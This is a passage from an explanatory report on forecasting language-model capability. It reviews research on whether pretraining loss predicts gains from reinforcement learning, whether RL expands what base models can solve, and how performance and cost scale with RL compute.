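Chess has a tiny vocabulary and requires no knowledge of the world, so the law might not apply to ordinary language. Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Lower loss again predicted higher success after RL, and the relationship became tighter as RL compute grew. The slope again rose with the amount of pretraining text.

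This is a useful replication, but all 14 checkpoints come from one model trained on one mixture of text. Loss fell as the model saw more text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of longer training.

### RL on very early checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how early in pretraining RL starts to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied RL directly to checkpoints from throughout that run. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised pass@1 on school-level word problems from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did about as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

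Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, whether a run improved at all depended partly on the random seed. The 18% figure excludes the runs that failed to improve. Theory predicts this sensitivity to the seed when the base model rarely produces an answer worth rewarding.

Competition mathematics was harder, and RL directly on the checkpoints helped less. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of improving the base model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text scored higher before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. Keeping the original model size and adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning substantially increased the gain from RL.

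The larger model's result fits hypothesis 1, at least in percentage points. The results with the added text support the idea that the gain depends on the base model, but pretraining loss on general text might barely reflect the relevant difference. The base model's pass@k on the test problems was a better indicator and rose together with post-RL pass@k. This indicator is close to coverage, which RL needs according to the theory.

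### Where more pretraining stops helping

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 models, most with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, in four stages: pretraining on educational web text, continued pretraining on mathematical text, supervised fine-tuning and RL. Additional general pretraining improved the 1-billion-parameter model's performance in mathematics after RL up to about 80 billion tokens, and then did little. Performance on some tests outside mathematics fell after 160 billion tokens.

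Shen and colleagues point out that such saturation is compatible with a steady link between loss and capability if loss also levels off. The scores before and after RL are better evidence about the hypotheses. The table gives the average success rate on two mathematics tests for models that received the same 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining and the same amount of RL.

| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
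|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points |

RL adds between 4 and 6 points even though the scores before RL range from 11% to 22%. This looks much more like a constant gain than the chess results do. Pretraining loss also appears to rank two of the models in the table in the wrong order. Both were pretrained on 80 billion tokens, so the larger one should have the lower loss, but it scored slightly worse than the smaller one both before and after RL. The difference is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

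Changing the amount of mathematical text had a much larger effect. Without continued pretraining, RL sometimes made a model worse than it was after fine-tuning alone, for instance when the model answered by majority vote over 16 attempts. RL tended to help more as the amount of mathematical text increased, but the models also got worse at general language tests because they forgot some of what they had learned earlier. A forecaster who looked only at those tests would have expected a decline, even though mathematical ability after RL was rising.

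### Larger models in one family

The experiments so far stop at 4 billion parameters. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, went up to 72 billion by applying RL to Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained seven sizes, starting at 0.5 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their law concerns the share of test problems a model gets wrong, F:

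log F = −k(N)·log C_RL + E(N), with k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters, and k(N) measures how quickly RL reduces its errors. If k were 0.1, for example, ten times the RL compute would multiply the error rate by 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79, so a model that failed half the problems would now fail about 40%. The second formula makes k rise with model size towards a limit, K_max, and reach half that limit at size N₀. (The paper calls F "test loss", but it has nothing to do with predicting text.)

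Larger models learned faster, which supports hypothesis 2, but the advantage of size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because a smaller model can train for more steps. A law fitted to the six smaller sizes predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress well.

This can be true even though the larger model in Bansal and colleagues' experiment gained no more than the smaller one, because a larger model can learn faster without gaining more in total. Bansal and colleagues trained until progress stopped and measured the total gain, while Tan and colleagues measured the speed of improvement. Tan and colleagues also didn't relate their results to pretraining loss, so their law shows an effect of model size. Applying it to loss requires assuming that larger Qwen models predict text better.

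The gains were also narrow. RL on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely helped with code or science questions, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A broad index of capability would therefore rise by much less than the mathematics score.

### Similar base models that respond differently

Two base models with the same pretraining loss but very different results after RL would most directly challenge the link between pretraining loss and capability. Some released models of similar size come close to this case. *OctoThinker* (2025) applied the same RL to Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen model improved steadily and wrote longer solutions. The Llama model gained little or got worse, and often opened with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

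The choice of problems can also affect base models differently. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), harder mathematics problems made RL work better for Qwen2.5-7B but caused Mistral-7B's training to collapse, because that model too rarely produced an answer that earned a reward. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise concludes that RL scaling depends on how the base model and the problems interact, as well as on total compute.

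A model's score before RL can also be a poor guide to its score afterward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gave models from two families increasing amounts of supervised fine-tuning before RL. More fine-tuning raised the Mistral models' scores both before and after RL. It also raised the Qwen3 models' scores substantially before RL, but their scores after RL stayed the same. Fine-tuning on short, simple examples raised scores quickly before RL, but the models then gained much less from RL.

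These comparisons show that parameter count and earlier scores do not reliably predict results across model families. However, none of them establishes that the base models had equal loss on the same text, so a difference in loss could still explain part of the contrast.

Experiments that change one thing within a model family are cleaner. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. In four of the five groups of models they trained, the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not give the best results after supervised fine-tuning. For 1-billion-parameter Llama-style models, a weight decay of 0.5 minimised loss, but 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The experiments did not include RL, so it is unknown whether the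 reversal would persist with it.

Checkpoints with similar test scores can also respond differently to fine-tuning, depending on when in a run they were taken. Developers normally make parameter updates smaller towards the end of pretraining, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run misses this step. Qi and colleagues compared a model fully trained on 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run. The two scored 49.4% and 49.1% on general language tests. After the same fine-tuning, pass@16 on the easiest competition problems was 18.0% for the fully trained model and 9.4% for the checkpoint. This casts some doubt on results from mid-run checkpoints, including those of Bansal and colleagues. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem in their mathematics experiment by completing the step of smaller updates separately for every checkpoint.

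Small differences in the pretraining data can determine whether RL works. Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to judge whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. RL usually succeeded when 10% of the pretraining examples included the intermediate steps, but not reliably when 5% did, after the same amount of pretraining. The base model also seems to determine which problems RL can fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared eighteen training runs on two base models and found that runs from the same base model tended to fix the same problems, and that these problems differed between the two base models.

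### How far the experiments favour hypothesis 2

There is good evidence that the result of RL depends on the base model, and that loss ranks models well when they share a training recipe. This counts against hypothesis 3 as a general rule, but it is weaker evidence for hypothesis 2 specifically. Better base models gained more percentage points in chess and learned faster in the Qwen family, but gains were nearly constant in EvoLM, and the chess gains also look almost constant when measured in odds.

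The experiments in which loss best predicted performance after RL were also easy tests. Many measures of scale would have ranked the models in nearly the same order as loss, as with the public models in Ivanov's analysis. A harder test would pretrain models of several sizes with several recipes, pick ones with equal loss, and give them the same RL until they stop improving. If their results still differed greatly, loss would be failing to capture something important. The experiments with mathematical text and weight decay suggest that loss would fail to capture something, but they don't show how much.

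Even a clear result might not carry over to the largest models. The biggest pretraining runs in the chess sweep used 6.5 × 10^19 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Most of the RL runs were short, and nearly all rewarded answers to puzzles or mathematics problems, whereas companies also want models that can complete long projects. Developers may also stop separating pretraining from RL. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary text with the model's own successful attempts during training, and reached higher accuracy on reasoning puzzles than separate stages did for the same total compute. If developers adopt this approach from early in training, forecasters may have no base model whose loss they can measure.

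For now, Shen and colleagues' method is most useful to a company forecasting its own next model, because the company knows the loss and the RL budget and can fit the law to earlier models built in nearly the same way. An outside analyst comparing companies usually doesn't know the RL budgets and can't assume that the recipes match, so the analyst can infer much less about the difference in capability from the same difference in loss.

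## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what the base model can do

The chess law can predict a future model only if RL keeps having the same kind of effect as developers scale it up. Researchers disagree about what that effect is. Some think RL only sharpens a model, so that it usually gives the correct answers that the base model gave occasionally. In that case the base model limits what RL can achieve, and pretraining loss might still track that limit. Others think RL can build skills that the base model lacked in any usable form, in which case a forecast from loss could be too low by an unknown amount.

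### Evidence for a ceiling

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL by giving both versions many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is large, it estimates how many problems the model can solve within a practical budget. At k = 1,000, a model will probably solve a problem if each attempt has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If RL adds new abilities, the trained model should still score higher than the base model when k is large.

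In these tests, reinforcement learning (RL) did not take models beyond what their base models could do. The mathematics comparisons used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test. The RL-trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens to hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The same reversal appeared in coding and in mathematics with pictures, although most of the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

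The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level problems and tracked its scores during RL:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

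On new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5 points. The RL-trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models could not. Of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

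Even if this ceiling is real, pretraining loss alone isn't enough to forecast capability. The same base model scored 10% before RL and 28% after it, and could in principle reach 69%. Six RL algorithms all left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's score and that 69%, and a forecaster would still have to predict how much of the gap future RL will close.

### Lucky guesses

One objection is that a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each.

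Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. In school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 clear cases and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. Coding gives better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

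The AIME check may have been lenient. The paper prints two base-model solutions as correct, and one of them contains two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The method in that step is sound, so the answer wasn't a blind guess, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

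The paper's argument from perplexity is weaker. The RL-trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that the base model could already have written them. But if RL makes a 1,000-token solution a thousand times more likely, the base model's loss on that solution is only ln 1,000 / 1,000 ≈ 0.007 nats per token higher than the trained model's. Perplexity can therefore hardly distinguish a solution that the base model writes once in ten attempts from one it writes once in ten thousand.

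### Longer training

The RL runs may also have been too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged RL) project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more kinds of task. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. When progress stalled, the team often reset the KL penalty's reference model to a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back toward its starting point. Average pass@1 rose by 15 points in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 in logic puzzles.

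Pass@1 gains of this kind are compatible with sharpening. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL for the stronger claim that RL expanded what the model could solve, on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions, where the starting model did badly. That starting model had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so comparing it with a plain base model is complicated. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions, unlike RL, raises pass@k at every k they tested.

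### Combining skills

Base models in the pass@k comparisons could already solve most of the problems with enough attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL was therefore unlikely to teach them anything new. They designed a task that the model could not have seen in pretraining, using 25 functions with meaningless names that transform a string of letters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters, turning "aab" into "ab".

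Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It then trained with RL on problems that applied two functions in a row, with the definitions hidden and a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems used functions absent from the RL problems. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, though the model had never practised more than two functions in a row. RL on single functions left both accuracies near zero. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the two-function problems never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems.

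On one- and two-function problems, extra attempts closed the gap between the models, as in the earlier comparisons. On five-function problems, the gap widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. This shows that RL let the model find solutions that the original model could not practically find through repeated sampling, although any model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts.

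Whether the skill was new is less clear. Before RL, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination altogether, for example by working through only one function. The model had just been fine-tuned on single functions, which may have suppressed an earlier ability to follow nested instructions. In that case, RL would have partly restored an old skill. The skill did carry over to a number puzzle called Countdown, where accuracy rose from 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned Countdown's basic operations.

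### Tasks that the model never solved

Sun and colleagues tested RL on puzzles based on the computer game Manufactoria, which they rewrote in their own programming notation. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a coloured tape only if it contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Before RL, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and RL that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress.

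The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when well under 1% of programs were complete solutions, so the team went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for another 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Anyone extrapolating from the first 400 of those steps would have predicted failure.

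If the 100 test problems each got 128 attempts, the base model could fail all 12,800 and still have a success rate of about one in 4,000. So the result doesn't show that RL created a skill from nothing. But pass@128 didn't limit what RL could achieve in this experiment, because RL learned from partial credit, which the base model's rate of complete solutions doesn't measure.

On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on problems combining features it had practised separately rose from almost zero before RL to 60–70%, but it stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different idea, such as finding motion that repeats perfectly.

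### The edge of the model's competence

Much of this disagreement could come from how hard the RL problems were for each base model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling all the training data. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

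On problems of the familiar length, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. These gains disappeared when the RL problems were already familiar or far too hard.

A second experiment varied the pretraining data. Most of the problems were set in one context, such as animals in a zoo, and a small share were two-operation problems set in another, such as teachers in a school. RL then used both contexts equally. When the second context made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, RL did not transfer the model's reasoning to it. When it made up 1%, the reasoning transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

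This difference could easily go unnoticed in the average loss. If the second context makes up 1% of the text used to measure loss, and the extra exposure lowers the loss on it by 1 nat, the average falls by only 0.01 nats, even though whether RL works depends on that exposure.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) produced several of the conflicting results with a single task. The model had to transform a five-digit string using two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit without carrying. Each problem chained two to four steps and used both operations at least once. For example, a two-step problem turns 41725 into 17254 and then 47254. Qwen3-1.7B first learned each operation separately, then was trained on 0, 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. The RL that followed was the same in all three cases.

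| Worked combinations | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

With no worked examples that combined the two operations, RL taught the model nothing, even though the model performed each operation perfectly on its own. With 100 examples, RL greatly increased the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts, which looks like a new skill. With 300, the model could already solve most of the problems before RL, and RL mainly made it more reliable.

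Another model, Gemma-3-1B, reached 50% at pass@64 without any worked combinations. It too had failed every test problem before RL, but Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to start improving the model.

This may also explain why *Select and Improve* (2026), in apparent conflict with Yuan's results, reports no gain from RL on combined problems unless the model has first seen some worked combinations. Yuan's Llama model could already solve many two-function problems with repeated attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. When successes are very rare, a little supervised training can help more than a lot of RL. On strings transformed by four functions, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combinations reached 40–48%,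 and RL then raised that to 50–61%, with half the total training tokens.

### Larger models and agents

Most of the evidence for new skills comes from small models and artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters on chains of three problems, where later problems depend on earlier answers. The largest model averaged 58% accuracy after ordinary RL and 78% after RL that included chains of two problems, so the skill of combining steps seems trainable at this size too. But the experiment compares two kinds of RL and averages over eight attempts, so it doesn't test whether either model went beyond what its base model could do with many attempts.

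Agents, which act in several rounds and see the result of each action, provide a more direct test. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds in each attempt. On tasks that required combining several uses of a tool, the RL-trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found the RL-trained agent ahead at every number of attempts tested. In single-answer mathematics, by contrast, the base model overtakes the RL-trained model as attempts increase. The agent results make it much less plausible that the base model's pass@k is a general limit on what RL can achieve.

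Sharpening each step could produce this result without teaching the model any new single-step skill. In the earlier example of 20 steps with a 50% chance of success at each, the base model completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so it has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

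The base model's pass@k on whole tasks is therefore a particularly poor estimate of the limit of what RL can achieve on long projects. Its success rate on individual steps may be a better guide, and pretraining loss could still help predict that rate. Testing this would require giving the same agent training to several base models with different losses, since comparing one model before and after RL can't show whether a model with lower loss would have gained more.

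## How capability grows with reinforcement learning compute

Forecasters need to know how far RL can improve a model, how much compute each further gain takes, and how long developers can keep paying for that compute. If RL compute can keep growing quickly, forecasters should include it as a second source of growth alongside pretraining. If most of the gain since 2024 came from raising a tiny RL budget to a normal size, they should count that gain once and then expect slower progress.

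### The curve of a single run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on how performance depends on RL compute (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured the model's pass rate on them. Apart from a fast rise at the very start, the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve as RL compute C increased:

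R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Here is an invented run with R₀ = 20%, A = 65%, C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 1:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 42.5% | |
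| 10,000 | 50.0% | 7.5 points |
| 20,000 | 56.0% | 6.0 points |
| 40,000 | 60.0% | 4.0 points |
| 80,000 | 62.4% | 2.4 points |

With B = 2, the run would reach 62.4% after only 20,000 GPU-hours, but the ceiling would still be 65%. A more efficient method gets to the ceiling sooner, but the model can't exceed it unless A increases.

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 100,000. The fit predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual form for pretraining loss, did much worse, predicting a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when the team left the first 5,000 GPU-hours out of the fit. The S-curve's forecast was impressively accurate, but it extrapolated over only a doubling of compute, far less than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss did.

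The ceiling also applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches. Some methods that did better at small compute budgets fell behind at larger ones. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the RL compute. So a flattening curve shows that more RL compute will add little under the current setup, which a developer can often change.

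Such curves may not reflect general capability. With small batches, the model kept improving on held-out problems from the training collection even after its scores on separate benchmarks stopped rising.

### Straight lines that may bend

Several other groups, including Shen and colleagues in their work on chess, describe RL progress with a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so a line and an S-curve can fit the same data but give different forecasts.

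Researchers at Berkeley tested both formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted each curve to the first 200 steps of RL on Qwen3-14B, then trained to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the early steps almost perfectly. When the training problems were all mathematics, the model's progress stayed closer to the straight line. When the team added coding problems, progress levelled off and the straight line predicted too much. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for coding and planning. The paper also proves that, in a simplified model of RL, both formulas approximate progress over a limited range. This explains why they fit well but does not justify extending them far.

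Companies report that performance rises in a straight line over longer runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes steady gains in mathematics and coding over thousands of RL steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern for pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, and smooth improvement on tasks the model had not trained on. But companies have a reason to publish their best runs, and a pass rate must flatten before it reaches 100%.

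A measure without a maximum can avoid that last problem. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL outside language models, uses one such measure, the Elo ratings that rank chess players by their results. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and predictions held up over a hundredfold increase. Some of the flattening in language-model results may therefore come from the tests, but not all of it, because the longest run by Khatri and colleagues flattened at 65%, with many problems left to solve.

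### Ord's comparison with inference compute

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case that RL is a poor long-term source of growth. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, starts from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. They plot scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The scores below are Ord's readings, and the last column follows from them:

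| Chart | Compute multiplied by | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference compute | 100 | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL compute | 100 | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The slope for RL compute is about half that for inference compute, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (a factor of 100), but about four in RL compute (a factor of 10,000).

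Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. Ord cites two earlier estimates that matching such a step takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three tenfold increases. By Ord's reckoning, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, so RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce another gain of that size.

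The final number is very sensitive to the slopes because they end up in an exponent. Taken literally, the readings in the table imply that RL needs between 4,000 and 7,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%, which Ord rounds up to 10,000. If RL's slope were two-thirds that of inference compute instead of half, RL would need 1,000 times more compute for the same gain, and the GPT-sized jump would need about 30,000 times more instead of a million. In addition, one of the two conversion estimates comes from board games.

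The data are also limited, since all the RL curves come from one company and one competition. Ord adds that o3 needs only a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, as the rule predicts for ten times more RL. GPT-5 improves on o3 by a similar amount in coding and science, but Ord infers GPT-5's extra RL from the rule, so that comparison can't confirm the rule. Better algorithms and better training problems probably also helped o3, in which case the charts overstate how much the extra RL compute helped.

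However, experiments by Khatri and colleagues show that Ord's slope changes with the training recipe and the base model, so a developer who improves both can get more from the same compute. Ord's rule of thumb is reasonable evidence that scaling up RL compute improved OpenAI's early reasoning models less than scaling up inference compute did, but it is weak evidence about how much RL a future GPT-sized jump would take.

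### How much a reward can teach

In a companion essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord attributes RL's poor scaling to how little a model learns from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 5% success rate, the average is 0.29 bits. In pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits for most of the run, because the model can't fully predict it.

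An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 1 bit, while the same amount of pretraining text yields about 30,000 bits. For an agent task of a million tokens, the gap is a factor of about 3 million.

These figures are upper limits, as Ord acknowledges, and a bit of reward may be far more useful than a bit of text, because much of what a model learns from the internet is the exact wording of comments that nobody needs. Outside estimates put DeepSeek-R1's RL stage at about 2 trillion tokens. If every attempt had 10,000 tokens and a pass-or-fail reward, the rewards contained at most 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. R1 still roughly matched o1 on benchmarks. So little information could be enough if RL mostly selects among things the base model can already do, since selecting takes much less information than learning from scratch.

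Developers can also provide more information per attempt. One way is to give partial credit, which got RL started on the Manufactoria puzzles that the model had never solved. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another, which the company used for its coding model. When the model makes a mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the developers insert a short hint at that point and record the model's new probabilities for the next tokens. They then train the model to give those probabilities without the hint. This corrects the model where it went wrong, even if the attempt runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

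Ord guesses that scarce information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than its depth. Meta's gains on unpractised tasks count against this, while the Berkeley team's Qwen experiments and a matching run on Google's Gemma 3 give it some support. Qwen and Gemma both got better at mathematics after the same mathematical RL, but on many other kinds of task one improved and the other got worse.

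### RL's share of training compute

How long RL can keep growing fast depends on how much of the training budget it already uses. Companies publish little about this, and the best-documented figures vary widely:

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 operations | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 operations | under 1% |
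| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 operations | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | not published | about equal |

The R1-Zero figure comes from Khatri and colleagues, who cite DeepSeek's paper. Ord read the Grok 4 figure off a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video. The rest are estimates from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. The Microsoft and Nvidia models needed little RL partly because they had first been trained on solutions written by other reasoning models. The two DeepSeek figures differ by a factor of five even though the models are closely related, so none of these numbers is strong evidence on its own.

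OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, but has not said how much either model used. Epoch AI concludes that the tenfold figure almost certainly refers to the RL stage. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model. If so, OpenAI's flagship models improved for 18 months with no change in pretraining loss.

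*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the most complete accounting from 2026, covers an open-model project. It reports that RL took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the project's compute excluding the compute used to generate data in advance, and predicts that this share will rise. The predicted rise fits the chess experiments, where the best share for RL rose with the compute budget. The paper doesn't cover the share at the leading companies, which could be much higher.

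### Growth from a small base

Expanding RL is cheap at first. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total cost of training by 9%. The next tenfold increase makes RL cost as much as pretraining and raises the total by 82%. The one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord uses this calculation to argue that the cheap gains are nearly over. In November 2025 he estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs, which they can't do again.

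Epoch AI made the same argument about growth rates in 2025. RL compute had grown tenfold in the few months between o1 and o3, while compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute can grow faster than total training compute only until it makes up a large part of that total.

Suppose total training compute starts at 100 units and grows fourfold a year. RL compute starts at 1 unit, grows tenfold every four months until it reaches half of the total, and then stays at half. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points to some capability score. This is close to Ord's reading for AIME, except that the score has no maximum.

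| Month | Total compute | RL compute | RL growth in four months | Points gained from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | | |
| 4 | 159 | 10 | 10× | 15 |
| 8 | 252 | 100 | 10× | 15 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 2× | 4.5 |
| 16 | 635 | 317 | 1.6× | 3 |
| 20 | 1,008 | 504 | 1.6× | 3 |

RL adds 30 points in the first eight months. After it catches up, it adds 9 points a year, so another 30 points takes more than three years. RL can therefore provide both a one-time gain and lasting growth. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first eight months would expect 45 points a year, five times the later rate, while one who ignored RL would miss both the jump and the slower growth after it.

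Nobody outside the companies can say exactly when the catch-up ends. Epoch AI thought it could happen within about a year, and xAI appears to have finished by mid-2025, judging by Grok 4. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to finishing that November.

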